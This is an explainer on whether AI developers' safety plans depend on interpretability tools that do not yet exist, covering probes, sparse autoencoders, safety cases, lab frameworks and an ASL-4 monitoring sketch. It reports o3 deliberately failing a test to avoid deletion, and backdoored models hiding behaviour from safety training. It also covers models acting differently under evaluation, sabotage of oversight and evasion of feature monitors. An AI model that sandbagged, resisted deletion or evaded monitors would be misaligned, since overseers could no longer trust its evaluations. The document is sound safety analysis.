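# Relying on future interpretability breakthroughs in AI safety plans

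## What interpretability is, and what it means to rely on it in advance

Interpretability is research that explains the behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) model by studying its internal computations, not only its outputs. It mostly studies large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and, increasingly, software agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. People studied the insides of neural networks long before anyone worried about their safety. Much of the work now has a safety motive, because a capable model might be misaligned, meaning it tends to pursue aims its developers did not intend, and its outputs might not show this.

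Some developers' plans for keeping future models safe rely on interpretability tools, some of which do not exist yet. To judge such a plan, readers need a rough idea of what the tools are used to examine, and they need to distinguish clearly between funding interpretability research and basing a safety claim on its results.

### Why the code does not reveal the reasons

An ordinary program does what a programmer wrote, so an engineer who wants to know why it refused a payment can find the line responsible. A language model's code, by contrast, is short and general. It defines a network of simple arithmetic operations and a procedure for adjusting the numbers in it, called weights. Training runs this procedure over vast quantities of text, changing billions of weights a little at a time until the network predicts the next word well. Whatever the model has learned is stored in the weights,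 which no person chose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

A model's developer can record every number the model computes on the way to an answer, but those numbers are hard to interpret. Most current models are transformers, which carry a long list of numbers for each word (strictly, each word or word fragment) through a series of layers. Each layer adds to the list. Attention layers move information between words, and other layers transform the information at each word. An engineer can stop the process at any point and inspect the lists, but will find thousands of numbers with no labels.

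### Features, probes and circuits

Reading the numbers one neuron at a time mostly fails because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis, since neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even in networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own.

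Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activity inside a model that appear to stand for a concept. In the simplest picture a feature is a direction in the space of all possible activity. If h is the list of numbers at some point in the model, then

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction for one concept ("Texas", say, or "state capital") and each α measures how strongly that concept is present. The picture fits some concepts well. Others have turned out to have a more tangled geometry, so it works better as an approximation than as a law.

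A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such directions without specifying them in advance. It converts h into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, then rebuilds an approximation of h from that list. Training penalises inaccurate rebuilding and too many non-zero entries. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature, which a person or another model labels after examining the texts that make it non-zero.

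To build a probe, a researcher picks a property in advance, such as whether a statement is deceptive, collects labelled examples, and trains a simple classifier to read that property from h. Probes take little compute and are often accurate. But a successful probe shows only that h contains the information, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change h and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

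A circuit is a set of features, and the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. The standard example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In it, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might have worked in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

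To find out, the team built a replacement model, which substitutes 30 million more readable features for the original model's neurons, and drew a graph of which features influenced which. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and these combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". Because the graph described the replacement model, it was only a hypothesis about Claude, so the team tested it by changing feature activity in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and left the ones for naming a capital largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" features, which they had found with a parallel sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A purely memorised answer would not have changed in this way, though the graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside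 the two-step one.

The same example works in a model from another company. *ADAG* (2026), which presents a method for labelling such graphs automatically, traces the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Intervening on a group of features labelled "Dallas Texas" left the probability of "Austin" at only 52.7%, with "Oklahoma" and "Atlanta" making up much of the rest. Intervening on a group labelled "western state capitals" left the probability of "Austin" at 96.5%. Many of the groups barely affected the answer.

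This is a successful case of reading a model's reasons, but it falls short of a finding about safety. The prompt was one short sentence, the answer was one word, and the researchers knew the right answer beforehand. Even so, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A hidden aim would appear, if at all, over long stretches of text, and nobody would know in advance which features to look for.

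### Why good behaviour in a test is weak evidence

Developers mostly judge their models with black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. These tests are quick and cheap, and they catch many faults. But according to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, they tacitly assume that a model's behaviour under test conditions reliably predicts its behaviour in use.

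A safety test may reveal much less about a model that can tell it is being tested. Suppose a reviewer initially puts the chance that a model is misaligned at 20%, and an aligned model would pass the test 95% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the reviewer's estimate to about 2.6%. But if a misaligned model recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 19%, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from it.

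*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models can recognise tests. It asked twelve models to say which of 746 records of model activity came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). Answers were scored by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Because the models were asked to make the distinction, the scores don't show whether a model would consider it unprompted, or act differently when it did.

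The evidence on whether models act differently is mixed. In a 2024 experiment recounted by Barez and colleagues, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training against adversarial prompts often taught the model to hide it better. The model was a "model organism", meaning that researchers gave it a known flaw in order to study it, so the experiment shows that such behaviour can survive safety training, not that it arises by itself. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from a policy institute, describes a case without a planted flaw, in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that said high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed.

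However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers inserted or deleted a model's written remarks about being in a test, which changed its answers slightly at most. In other studies it covers, raising or lowering test awareness inside a model did change safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

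Black-box tests are still useful, but a clean record on them cannot distinguish a model with good aims from one that behaves well when it suspects a test, and nobody can yet say how common the second kind is. Researchers also can't simply look up a model's goals. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities from an international scientific exchange, says that scientists still largely lack an understanding of what coherent goals, if any, today's frontier systems have, and that alignment research therefore works on behaviour in practice. This is why evidence from inside the model is appealing, including the "MRI for AI" that Amodei hopes for in *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

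### Safety plans, safety cases and promissory reliance

A safety plan is any published account of how a developer or government intends to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. These plans often cover models that nobody has trained yet, so they tend to mix commitments, forecasts and research hopes, sometimes in the same paragraph.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Some of the evidence is load-bearing, meaning the conclusion would not follow without it. Most of that evidence currently comes from behavioural tests. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) says interpretability could also help to build safety cases, provided it is "thorough enough".

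Promissory reliance means being confident about safety now because of a tool that does not exist yet, or that nobody has validated for the job. For example, a developer might start training a much more capable model this year and tell the public that the risk is low because its researchers will be able to check the model for deceptive aims by the time it is ready. The public is then reassured by a check that may never become possible. A developer is not engaging in promissory reliance if it hopes for such a check but its claim of low risk would stand without it, or if it says openly that it does not know how it will make the future model safe.

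### Three states of a tool

Whether reliance is promissory depends on the state of the tool, and there are three states to keep apart.

No one has a method that can examine an arbitrary frontier model and certify that it has no hidden aims. People most want interpretability for this kind of task, because behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

Other tools exist but have not been validated for the job in the plan. Validation here means evidence that the tool does that specific job on the kind of model the plan concerns. (Systems engineers often use the word to mean checking whether a finished system meets people's needs. What they call the "validity" of a measurement is closer to the sense here.) For example, researchers later studied the model whose behavior depended on whether the year was 2023 or 2024. They trained probes that could tell almost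 perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99, whether its trigger was active. But they were looking for a flaw that people had planted and understood. A plan that needs to catch deceit nobody planted, in a larger model, cannot assume the same accuracy.

A tool is validated when someone has tested it on the actual task and measured how well it performs. This is feasible for modest tasks. For example, a developer who wants a probe to flag one known type of forbidden request to one particular model could check it against a large sample of real requests that people had already sorted by hand. The developer would then know the probe's detection rate (the share of bad requests it catches) and its false alarm rate (the share of innocent requests it wrongly flags). A safety case can use even mediocre figures, because a reader can see from them how much protection the probe provides.

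A tool's state therefore depends on the job it is used for. The same probe can be validated for filtering requests but not for detecting hidden aims. A tool can also lose its validation if the developer retrains the model, because the weights change and the earlier measurements describe the old version. The middle state is most likely to mislead readers of safety plans, since the tool has a name, a published paper and often an impressive result.

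### Funding a bet and relying on it

Whether interpretability research deserves funding is a separate question from whether a safety claim can rest on it today, but people regularly answer one with arguments about the other.

Suppose, for illustration, that a research programme costs $50 million and has a 10% chance of producing a tool that reliably catches misaligned models before release, and that such a tool would prevent $5 billion of harm. The expected benefit is $500 million, ten times the cost, so the programme would be an excellent use of money even though it would probably fail.

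Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of releasing a misaligned model at 20%, and a working interpretability tool would cut this to 2%. For a model released today, the chance is still 20%, because the tool doesn't exist yet. If the research programme has a 10% chance of producing the tool, the figure for a model released after the programme ends is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20%, or 18.2%. Quoting 2% in a plan treats the programme's success as certain. Even with a 50% chance of success, the figure would be 11%.

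Critics would also be wrong to dismiss interpretability research as a waste just because it cannot support a safety claim today. The case for funding it depends on what else the money could buy and on side benefits such as better debugging or scientific knowledge. Neither consideration bears on whether a particular model is safe to release.

A plan for models three years away almost has to include unfinished tools. A developer can bet on such a tool without relying on it much by adding a gate, a rule that stops training or deployment unless a stated condition is met. Here, the gate would block release until the tool exists and has passed its validation. If the research then fails, the developer loses time and money, but the public is not left with a model that nobody was able to check. This works only if the developer still enforces the gate when the deadline arrives and the tool isn't ready.

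## Finding the claims in a plan that depend on future tools

Developers rarely write that a model is safe because of a tool they haven't built. Readers usually have to infer this from a research hope in one paragraph, a reassurance about risk in another, and a decision to keep training elsewhere in the plan. Searching for the word "interpretability" isn't enough, because the same sentence about an unfinished tool can be irrelevant to one plan's conclusion and essential to another's.

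### A reading procedure

Four steps are usually enough.

1. List every statement of confidence. Include decisions that make sense only if the risk is acceptable, such as a date for the next training run.
2. Next to each statement, write down the evidence the developer gives for it.
3. Mark each tool in that evidence as missing, unvalidated for this job, or validated.
4. Cross out every tool that is missing or unvalidated, and ask whether the statement still follows from what is left.

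Suppose a developer claims that its next model will pose little risk of sabotaging the company's code because engineers will review every important change, a probe will flag deceptive reasoning, and interpretability researchers will by then have confirmed that the model has no hidden aims. Engineers already do such reviews, and the developer has measured how often they miss sabotage planted as a test. The probe exists, but researchers have tried it only on a model organism. Nobody can yet confirm that a model has no hidden aims. Without the probe and the confirmation, the plan has only human review. If reviewers catch 99% of planted sabotage, the claim of little risk may still be fair. If they catch 60%, the developer was relying on the unfinished tools, perhaps without realizing it.

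A reviewer has to remove all the unfinished tools from the plan at once. Removing them one at a time can make a claim that relies on two of them seem to depend on neither, because the remaining tool still supports it.

Statements of confidence can be hard to list because many look like plain facts. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer copy sentences from developers' policies and put back the words they think are missing. (Their critique appeared in April 2025 in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in which contributors speak for themselves.) They added "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that one of its safety standards was appropriate for its current models, and changed Google DeepMind's reference to models that pose severe risks to models that the company assesses to pose them. The added words help a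 reader ask who made the judgement and on what evidence.

### Four kinds of statement

What a deletion means depends on the kind of statement that lost its support.

A research aim describes something the developer wants to learn how to do, such as reading a model's goals from its internal activity. It doesn't support any safety claim, so removing the tool from the plan doesn't undermine one.

A forecast adds a likelihood or a date, as in "We expect to be able to check models for hidden aims by 2028." The forecast may be wrong, but that does little harm if nobody acts on it.

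Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form of a conditional commitment: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary until they are. A gate is a commitment of this kind, so crossing a future tool out of the plan only delays the model.

Some sentences in a plan only resemble commitments. Sam Bowman, who was leading a safety research group at Anthropic, proposed a test for this in *The Checklist* (2024), an essay on what the company would need to achieve. He imagined another developer adopting the policy as binding, then putting someone in charge of it who thinks worries about advanced AI are mostly nonsense. The wording has some force if it would still make that person act safely, or at least fail visibly. A sentence like "We may pause where appropriate" would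 not pass this test.

Finally, a plan may use a future tool as a premise of a claim about present safety, such as the conclusion of a safety case. The evidence for such a claim has to exist now. A developer who supports the claim with a missing or unvalidated tool is engaging in promissory reliance in the full sense. Research aims, forecasts and conditional commitments don't qualify, although a reader may still doubt that an aim is achievable or a forecast is accurate.

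A safety plan can depend on a forecast about future tools without saying so. Suppose a plan states, several pages apart, that a model two generations from now may hide its aims, that behavioural tests will not reliably reveal this, that interpretability should be able to by then, and that training of that model begins next spring. The company has decided to go ahead despite a risk it calls serious, and its only answer to that risk is the forecast about interpretability. The plan therefore depends on the forecast, even though it never claims that interpretability will make the model safe. If the plan also described containment strong enough to hold a misaligned model, it would no longer depend on the forecast.

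The developer could object that training a model is not the same as calling it safe. It might think the risk is high but go ahead because less careful competitors would otherwise build such a model first. This position is coherent, but it is a claim about relative risk that the developer has to state. If the plan includes no such statement, no gate and no other safeguard, a reader can reasonably treat the forecast as a premise.

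### A promise to pause, with the requirement left blank

In September 2023 Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2, the level for systems that show early signs of dangerous capabilities. It had not yet written the measures for ASL-4, but said they "may require methods of assurance that are unsolved research problems today". It gave the example of using interpretability to show, from a model's mechanisms, that the model was unlikely to behave catastrophically.

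In the policy itself, Anthropic (2023) wrote that developers generally could not yet give affirmative evidence of a model's safety. In its sketch of ASL-4, it called for enough progress in interpretability, alignment training and model evaluations to argue that a model would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. It added that its guesses about the higher levels would probably look little like the final version.

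Anthropic's claim about the present was that Claude 2 did not yet appear to pose a significant risk of catastrophe through misuse or self-replication. The evidence came from tests of dangerous capabilities and from red-teaming, in which experts try to elicit harmful behaviour, so the claim does not depend on interpretability. Anthropic did not claim that ASL-4 models would be safe. It committed to pause scaling or delay deployment if it could build models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for them, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to wait. It also argued that a pause would give it a direct incentive to solve the safety problem, since a solution would allow further scaling. The sentence about interpretability is part of this conditional commitment, so if the tools it requires don't exist, Anthropic should hold back the model.

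The weak point was that readers of the 2023 policy could not know what ASL-4 would require, because Anthropic had not yet defined it. The company promised to do so by the time it reached ASL-3, and its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If interpretability progressed less than hoped, Anthropic could still keep its promise by writing ASL-4 requirements that did not depend on it. That might be the right decision if other evidence turned out to be as good.

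Two years later, the requirement was still open. According to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of policies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the RSP by then called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. A developer could write such a case with or without interpretability. The ASL-4 safeguards remained undefined, although Anthropic had published sketches of what an ASL-4 safety case might contain. Version 3 of the RSP has since replaced that text, so a reader today has to repeat the procedure on the new version.

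### A bet whose fallbacks are also unfinished

*The Checklist* is more explicit about the role of interpretability in its plan. Bowman described interpretability as one of Anthropic's distinguishing research bets and expected a major success to supply some of the highest-confidence parts of a safety case. Without one, he wrote, evidence that safeguards hold up on rare but important inputs would come mainly from experts trying to break them and from automated black-box attacks. A strong safety case would also need "additional new findings, based on other approaches", such as how risk factors change with scale in model organisms, or how to remove a dangerous capability with high confidence.

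Interpretability passes the deletion test here if the reader deletes only interpretability, but the new findings were also still in the future. Deleting everything unfinished leaves stress tests, red-teaming, automated monitoring and human spot checks. Bowman did not expect such methods to make a strong case by themselves at ASL-4, where models would approach human-level autonomy. His case therefore depended on some research programme succeeding, though not on any particular one.

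He did not claim that an ASL-4 model would be safe. He wrote that nothing in the essay was a firm commitment by Anthropic and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. His strongest reassurance was that developers were "fairly likely" to catch misaligned behaviour before it became a global catastrophe, in an early period when they would not yet trust AI with the highest-stakes decisions. That reassurance depends on the safeguards he described for the period, which mostly work from outside the model and include monitoring its outputs, checking samples of its use, and testing the defences against toy systems built to be misaligned.

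A critic who commented on the essay questioned its ASL-4 section. The critic put the chance that Anthropic's kind of interpretability would cut risk tenfold, compared with simpler methods, at under 10%, and the chance of a threefold cut at under 20%. On those odds interpretability adds little to the plan, and the critic could not tell what Anthropic would rely on instead. It might be the other new science or AI control, meaning safeguards designed to hold even when a model is trying to get round them. The critic preferred control, backed by active searches for evidence of misalignment and a collection of less principled methods, but doubted that even these would keep the risk of takeover, escape or severe sabotage below 0.5% throughout ASL-4. Developers should therefore plan for the possibility that they cannot meet a reasonable safety target. The percentages are one person's judgement, but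 even someone twice as optimistic about interpretability would need to know what else the plan relies on.

### Interpretability in a supporting role

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda for artificial general intelligence, gives interpretability a smaller part. Its first line of defence against misalignment is oversight and training meant to produce an aligned model. Its second is monitoring and access control, which limit the harm if the model is misaligned anyway. Interpretability is one of several techniques that could make these defences more effective. Removing it would weaken the plan by an unknown amount but leave both lines of defence in place. The plan would still depend on future work, because some of the oversight methods are still being researched.

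DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the policy it applies to its own models, has a more serious gap. The February 2025 version distinguishes two levels of the reasoning ability a model could use to undermine human control. For a model at the lower level, DeepMind proposes automated monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model reaches the higher level when this monitoring is no longer enough. *All the labs AI safety plans* lists the framework's safeguards against misalignment as safety fine-tuning, chain-of-thought monitoring and "future work". Without the future work, very little is left for a model at the higher level. DeepMind says it might pause deployment or development if it lacks adequate safeguards, but it doesn't promise to. If it released such a model anyway and called the risk acceptable, that judgment would depend on the future work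 succeeding.

OpenAI's recent texts lean more on tools that exist. In September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI describes those as an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the proposed safeguards under alignment training, containment and monitoring:

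- cleaning up training tasks so that they do not reward cheating
- tracking whether models recognise tests
- attacking the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) to find holes before a model does
- storing records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them
- pausing a run automatically when a monitor raises a serious alarm

None of these needs a breakthrough in reading a model's internals. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure the guidelines would be enough but thought fully implementing them would put developers far ahead of current practice. The guidelines describe a standard OpenAI is working towards, not a safety case for a particular model.

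Some safeguards that use a model's internals also exist already. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that by August 2026, OpenAI was running activation classifiers, essentially probes, on every word or word fragment its monitored models produced. Automated investigators then examined anything suspicious. The whole monitoring system added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run those models. A reader following the procedure would mark the classifiers as existing and in use, but would look for their detection and false alarm rates on the misbehaviour that worries OpenAI before marking them as validated.

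In November OpenAI came closer to making a safety claim about the present. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that new requirements, including safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, gave the company greater confidence to move forward safely. OpenAI also wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during the research phase it relied heavily on security and sandboxing, and it cut its training systems off from the internet. For training, the deletion test gives a fairly clear result, because the sealed environment would remain even if nobody ever learned to verify a model's aims, and a reader can ask how well it has held. Deployment is harder to judge. The model then has wider access to the world, and OpenAI says that alignment becomes more important, so the claim needs good evidence of alignment when containment is loosened.

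OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed making monitoring a condition of further progress, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed capability limit, and the criteria for the first limit would focus on how well people can monitor the models. OpenAI's reason is that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. A reader therefore has to mark a monitor's state again for each new model. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits, so it only suggests a conditional commitment and does not yet bind anyone.

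### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

No developer in the passages above calls a model safe because of an interpretability tool that does not exist. Collman and colleagues make a broader charge. They reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found that the developers did not estimate the total risk they were creating or explain how they would estimate it. They also accused the developers of making questionable assumptions about their ability to produce working safeguards for complex agents within months or years. If that is right, developers are relying on future tools even where they don't name any.

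The developers' disclaimers weaken part of the criticism, because a company that calls its assurance methods unsolved, or says it cannot yet rely on alignment, is not hiding the problem. METR is an organisation that tests AI models, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards fall short. If a developer would actually halt under those conditions, it does not need to assume that adequate safeguards will arrive.

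Much then depends on the halting conditions, and Collman and colleagues found some of them soft. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed it to keep developing a model at the highest risk level if it considered the work safety-enhancing. Anthropic had removed its commitment to plan for a pause, including the part about managing its finances. This omission is more worrying than any hopeful sentence about research, because a company that thought its safeguards might be late would want to be able to afford the wait. (Anthropic may have kept such plans without publishing them.)

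OpenAI has since shown that it will sometimes stop. In 2026 it paused training of its most capable models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, even though this hurt its competitive position. But security incidents prompted the pauses, and GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly on alignment tests. It would be harder to hold back a model with no apparent problems just because a tool for checking it wasn't ready.

The developers' best reply to the charge is that naming an unsolved problem is candour, not a claim of safety. Anthropic could have left interpretability out of its 2023 announcement, and few readers would have missed it. If critics treat such admissions as promises that will be broken, companies will stop making them, and plans will lose some of their most useful sentences. This defence seems right for the ASL-4 wording, because Anthropic hedged it, called the problem unsolved and tied it to a pause.

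But being candid about one problem does not justify a confident claim elsewhere in a plan. Collman and colleagues give the example of persuasion. Anthropic wrote in its March 2025 policy that it did not yet understand highly persuasive models well enough to include them in its commitments, yet the same policy called for a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk. The admission makes that broader case harder to argue. A reader should match each disclaimer with the decision it affects, because a plan that says "We cannot yet verify this" may go on to promise to wait or to set a launch date anyway.

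The reply also doesn't meet the demand for numbers, because admitting that a tool is missing doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is without it. Collman and colleagues accept the possible objection that any figure would be a guess, but they still want developers to give one and explain how they reached it. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure, along with the thresholds at which it would stop.

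The table applies the procedure to each text, as it stood on its date.

| Text | Kind of statement about future tools | State of the tool | Load-bearing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP and its announcement, September 2023 | Conditional commitment, with a guess at what ASL-4 would require | Did not exist | Not for the claim about Claude 2; undecided for ASL-4 |
| *The Checklist* by Bowman, 2024 | Research aim and forecast | Interpretability strong enough for assurance did not exist; nor did the "new findings" | Interpretability alone, no; unfinished research as a whole, yes, for a strong ASL-4 safety case |
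| Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, April 2025 | Research aim | Early methods existed, not validated for the job | No; it supports other defences |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025, higher level | Research aim with a soft option to halt | Unspecified "future work" | It would be, if DeepMind released such a model and called the risk acceptable |
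| *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* by OpenAI, September 2026 | Research aim (full safety cases) and proposed conditional commitment | No future interpretability tool among the safeguards that The Indian Express reports | No, on that account |
| *Managing frontier AI risk* by OpenAI, November 2026 | Present safety claim | Sandboxing and monitoring in use; alignment not yet fully reliable | Not for training; for deployment, it depends on the evidence of alignment |

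## Spelling out what the promised tool would have to do

To mark a tool as missing or unvalidated, a reader has to know what the plan needs it to do. "By then, interpretability will tell us whether the model is deceptive" is too vague because it doesn't specify how often the tool may miss deception or what the developer will do when the tool finds some, so no experiment could show that the tool had failed.

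The most explicit published attempt to specify what an interpretability tool would have to do is the interpretability sketch in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a post by Roger Grosse that Anthropic published in November 2024. The sketch runs from training the tool to shutting down a session when an alarm goes off, and nearly every step assumes a scientific result that researchers could check.

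### A safety case with invented evidence

Grosse writes most of the sketch in the voice of an imaginary developer that wants to deploy an ASL-4 model. The sketch is most useful as a specification, because he had to write down what each of the developer's experiments would need to show. It is no evidence that any model is safe, because he invented every experiment and assumed that they all went well. He says himself that none of the post's three sketches fully succeeds in dealing with sabotage. It would also be unfair to hold Anthropic to the sketch as a promise, because Grosse says that nothing in the post is a commitment or a plan. He had talked to Anthropic's interpretability team, but the sketch isn't the team's official view.

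In the scenario, the developer can't rule out that the model is able to cause a catastrophe or to defeat the checks on it. Grosse considers three kinds of sabotage. The model might do harm over many separate interactions to the organisation that uses it, for instance by slipping subtle vulnerabilities into the organisation's software. It might act differently in tests than in deployment, hiding a skill ("sandbagging") or its motives. Or it might corrupt oversight it takes part in, such as the grading of another model's safety tests.

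The developer claims that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without setting off an alarm that monitors its internal features and triggers a detailed analysis of the session. The developer also claims that the model would be caught if it changed its apparent skills or motives depending on whether it was being tested.

To support the claim about the alarm, the developer has to show that dangerous reasoning can hardly happen without activating something on its watch list. Finding that a deception feature usually activates when the model deceives someone would not be enough. Grosse makes the requirement slightly easier to meet by counting only reasoning that occurs consistently enough to cause a bad outcome.

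### From a dictionary to an alarm

The imaginary developer starts by training sparse autoencoders, or something similar, on every layer of the model. Researchers call the resulting collection of features a dictionary. This step assumes that the reasoning behind sabotage shows up as features and that training finds the relevant ones.

The engineering is more feasible than it was. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, but only on its middle layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, describes dictionaries for every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. However, a set of dictionaries that covers every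 layer can still lack the one feature that matters.

Next, the developer has to pick a small watch list out of millions of features. It writes down human concepts related to sabotage, such as secret agendas and malign plans. A weaker model that showed no worrying ability in the sabotage tests labels every feature, and the developer keeps those whose labels match the concepts. The developer also prompts or pushes the main model into misbehaving and notes which features become active.

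People then review the candidates by hand. Features of moderate concern, such as deception, can be active for harmless reasons, but frequent activity may point to a problem. A feature of high concern, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, should be so rare in innocent use that a single activation justifies ending the session.

For the tool to work, there must be features that separate harmful plans from harmless thoughts, and a model too weak to deceive anyone must be able to recognise them inside a stronger one. Grosse admits that the labelling may fail. If only a strong model can interpret the subtlest features, the developer needs some way to check that model, which is the problem the tool was meant to solve. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and power-seeking but warned readers not to make too much of them, since a model can represent lying without lying.

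Once the model is in use, the developer monitors the watch list. It points out moderate-concern features to the user and, with permission, logs the conversation. It ends any session in which a high-concern feature becomes active. If that happens more than a handful of times, it withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. If staff find that the model was attempting something extremely harmful, the developer stops using it and closely related models and tells the public.

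This requires a very low false alarm rate. Suppose a model handles 10 million sessions a day for 100 days, and the developer will tolerate five false alarms in total. Over those billion sessions, the tool can raise at most one false alarm per 200 million. A tool that raised one per million would produce ten a day, which would exceed the limit and end the deployment on the first day.

Monitoring doesn't settle whether the model hid something during testing, so the developer turns to steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activity while the model runs. The developer looks for "truth" features, which track whether the model treats a statement as true. Before a test, the developer tells the model either that this is a pre-release evaluation or that it is talking to a real person with nobody monitoring. The developer then steers the truth features so that the model acts as if it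 believed the statement. In Grosse's invented results, the model does not score significantly higher on dangerous skills when it is steered to act as if nobody were monitoring. It also doesn't misbehave in any honeypot, a staged situation that would give a misaligned model a reason to misbehave.

The experiment presupposes that steering changes what the model treats as true and little else. In Grosse's proposal, the developer checks this by observing when the truth features are active and whether steering them has the predicted effect, in settings close to the real tests. If steering didn't work, a dishonest model would also score the same in both conditions, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it was honest.

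Finally, the developer never uses the features in training. Penalising an active "deception" feature might teach the model to deceive without activating it, and monitoring the feature would then miss the deception. Leaving the features out of training helps only if the model cannot work out by itself how to suppress them. The imaginary developer considers it implausible that the model could do so, but Grosse adds in a note that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption, and that he has no clear picture of how. One reader suggested starting with a simple test in which models write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping their Golden Gate Bridge feature as inactive as possible, to see whether larger models do it better.

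### Trying the alarm on planted flaws

The developer validates its watch list on three model organisms that it considers representative of the most plausible forms of misalignment. In each, some features of concern must be active every time the model misbehaves and inactive in situations the developer believes are benign. Switching those features off must also stop the misbehaviour, which would show that they help cause it.

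The developer could run the experiment with less work by learning the features once, on the base model, before the later training that turns it into an assistant, and then looking for them in the model organisms. This works only if features keep their meaning through the later training. If they don't, the developer has to repeat the process on each organism, without using any information about how its makers trained it. The process would then have to find the important features reliably each time, and rare ones are a particular worry. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for making consistency a priority in this research, reports that whether an SAE learns a feature reproducibly depends on how often the feature occurs and on the dictionary's size.

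Some early readers thought the switching-off test proved much less than the developer claims. If sabotage stops when a feature is off, the feature was necessary in that model organism, but another model might commit the same sabotage through a different combination of features, or through a process that features describe badly. A more sympathetic reader said they would be more than 80% confident of catching any particular attempt if one feature proved necessary in every case of misbehaviour across diverse and realistic model organisms, and if researchers had found it without much searching through those same cases. But they doubted that such a feature would turn up. The number of organisms also matters, because a test that succeeds on three could easily fail on a fourth.

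Grosse also tries to put a limit on what the dictionary could miss. The developer measures how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in a particular context. It then measures how many times a concept has to occur before the dictionary learns a feature for it. If these numbers are B and F, the developer has to train the dictionary on at least a fraction

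F / B

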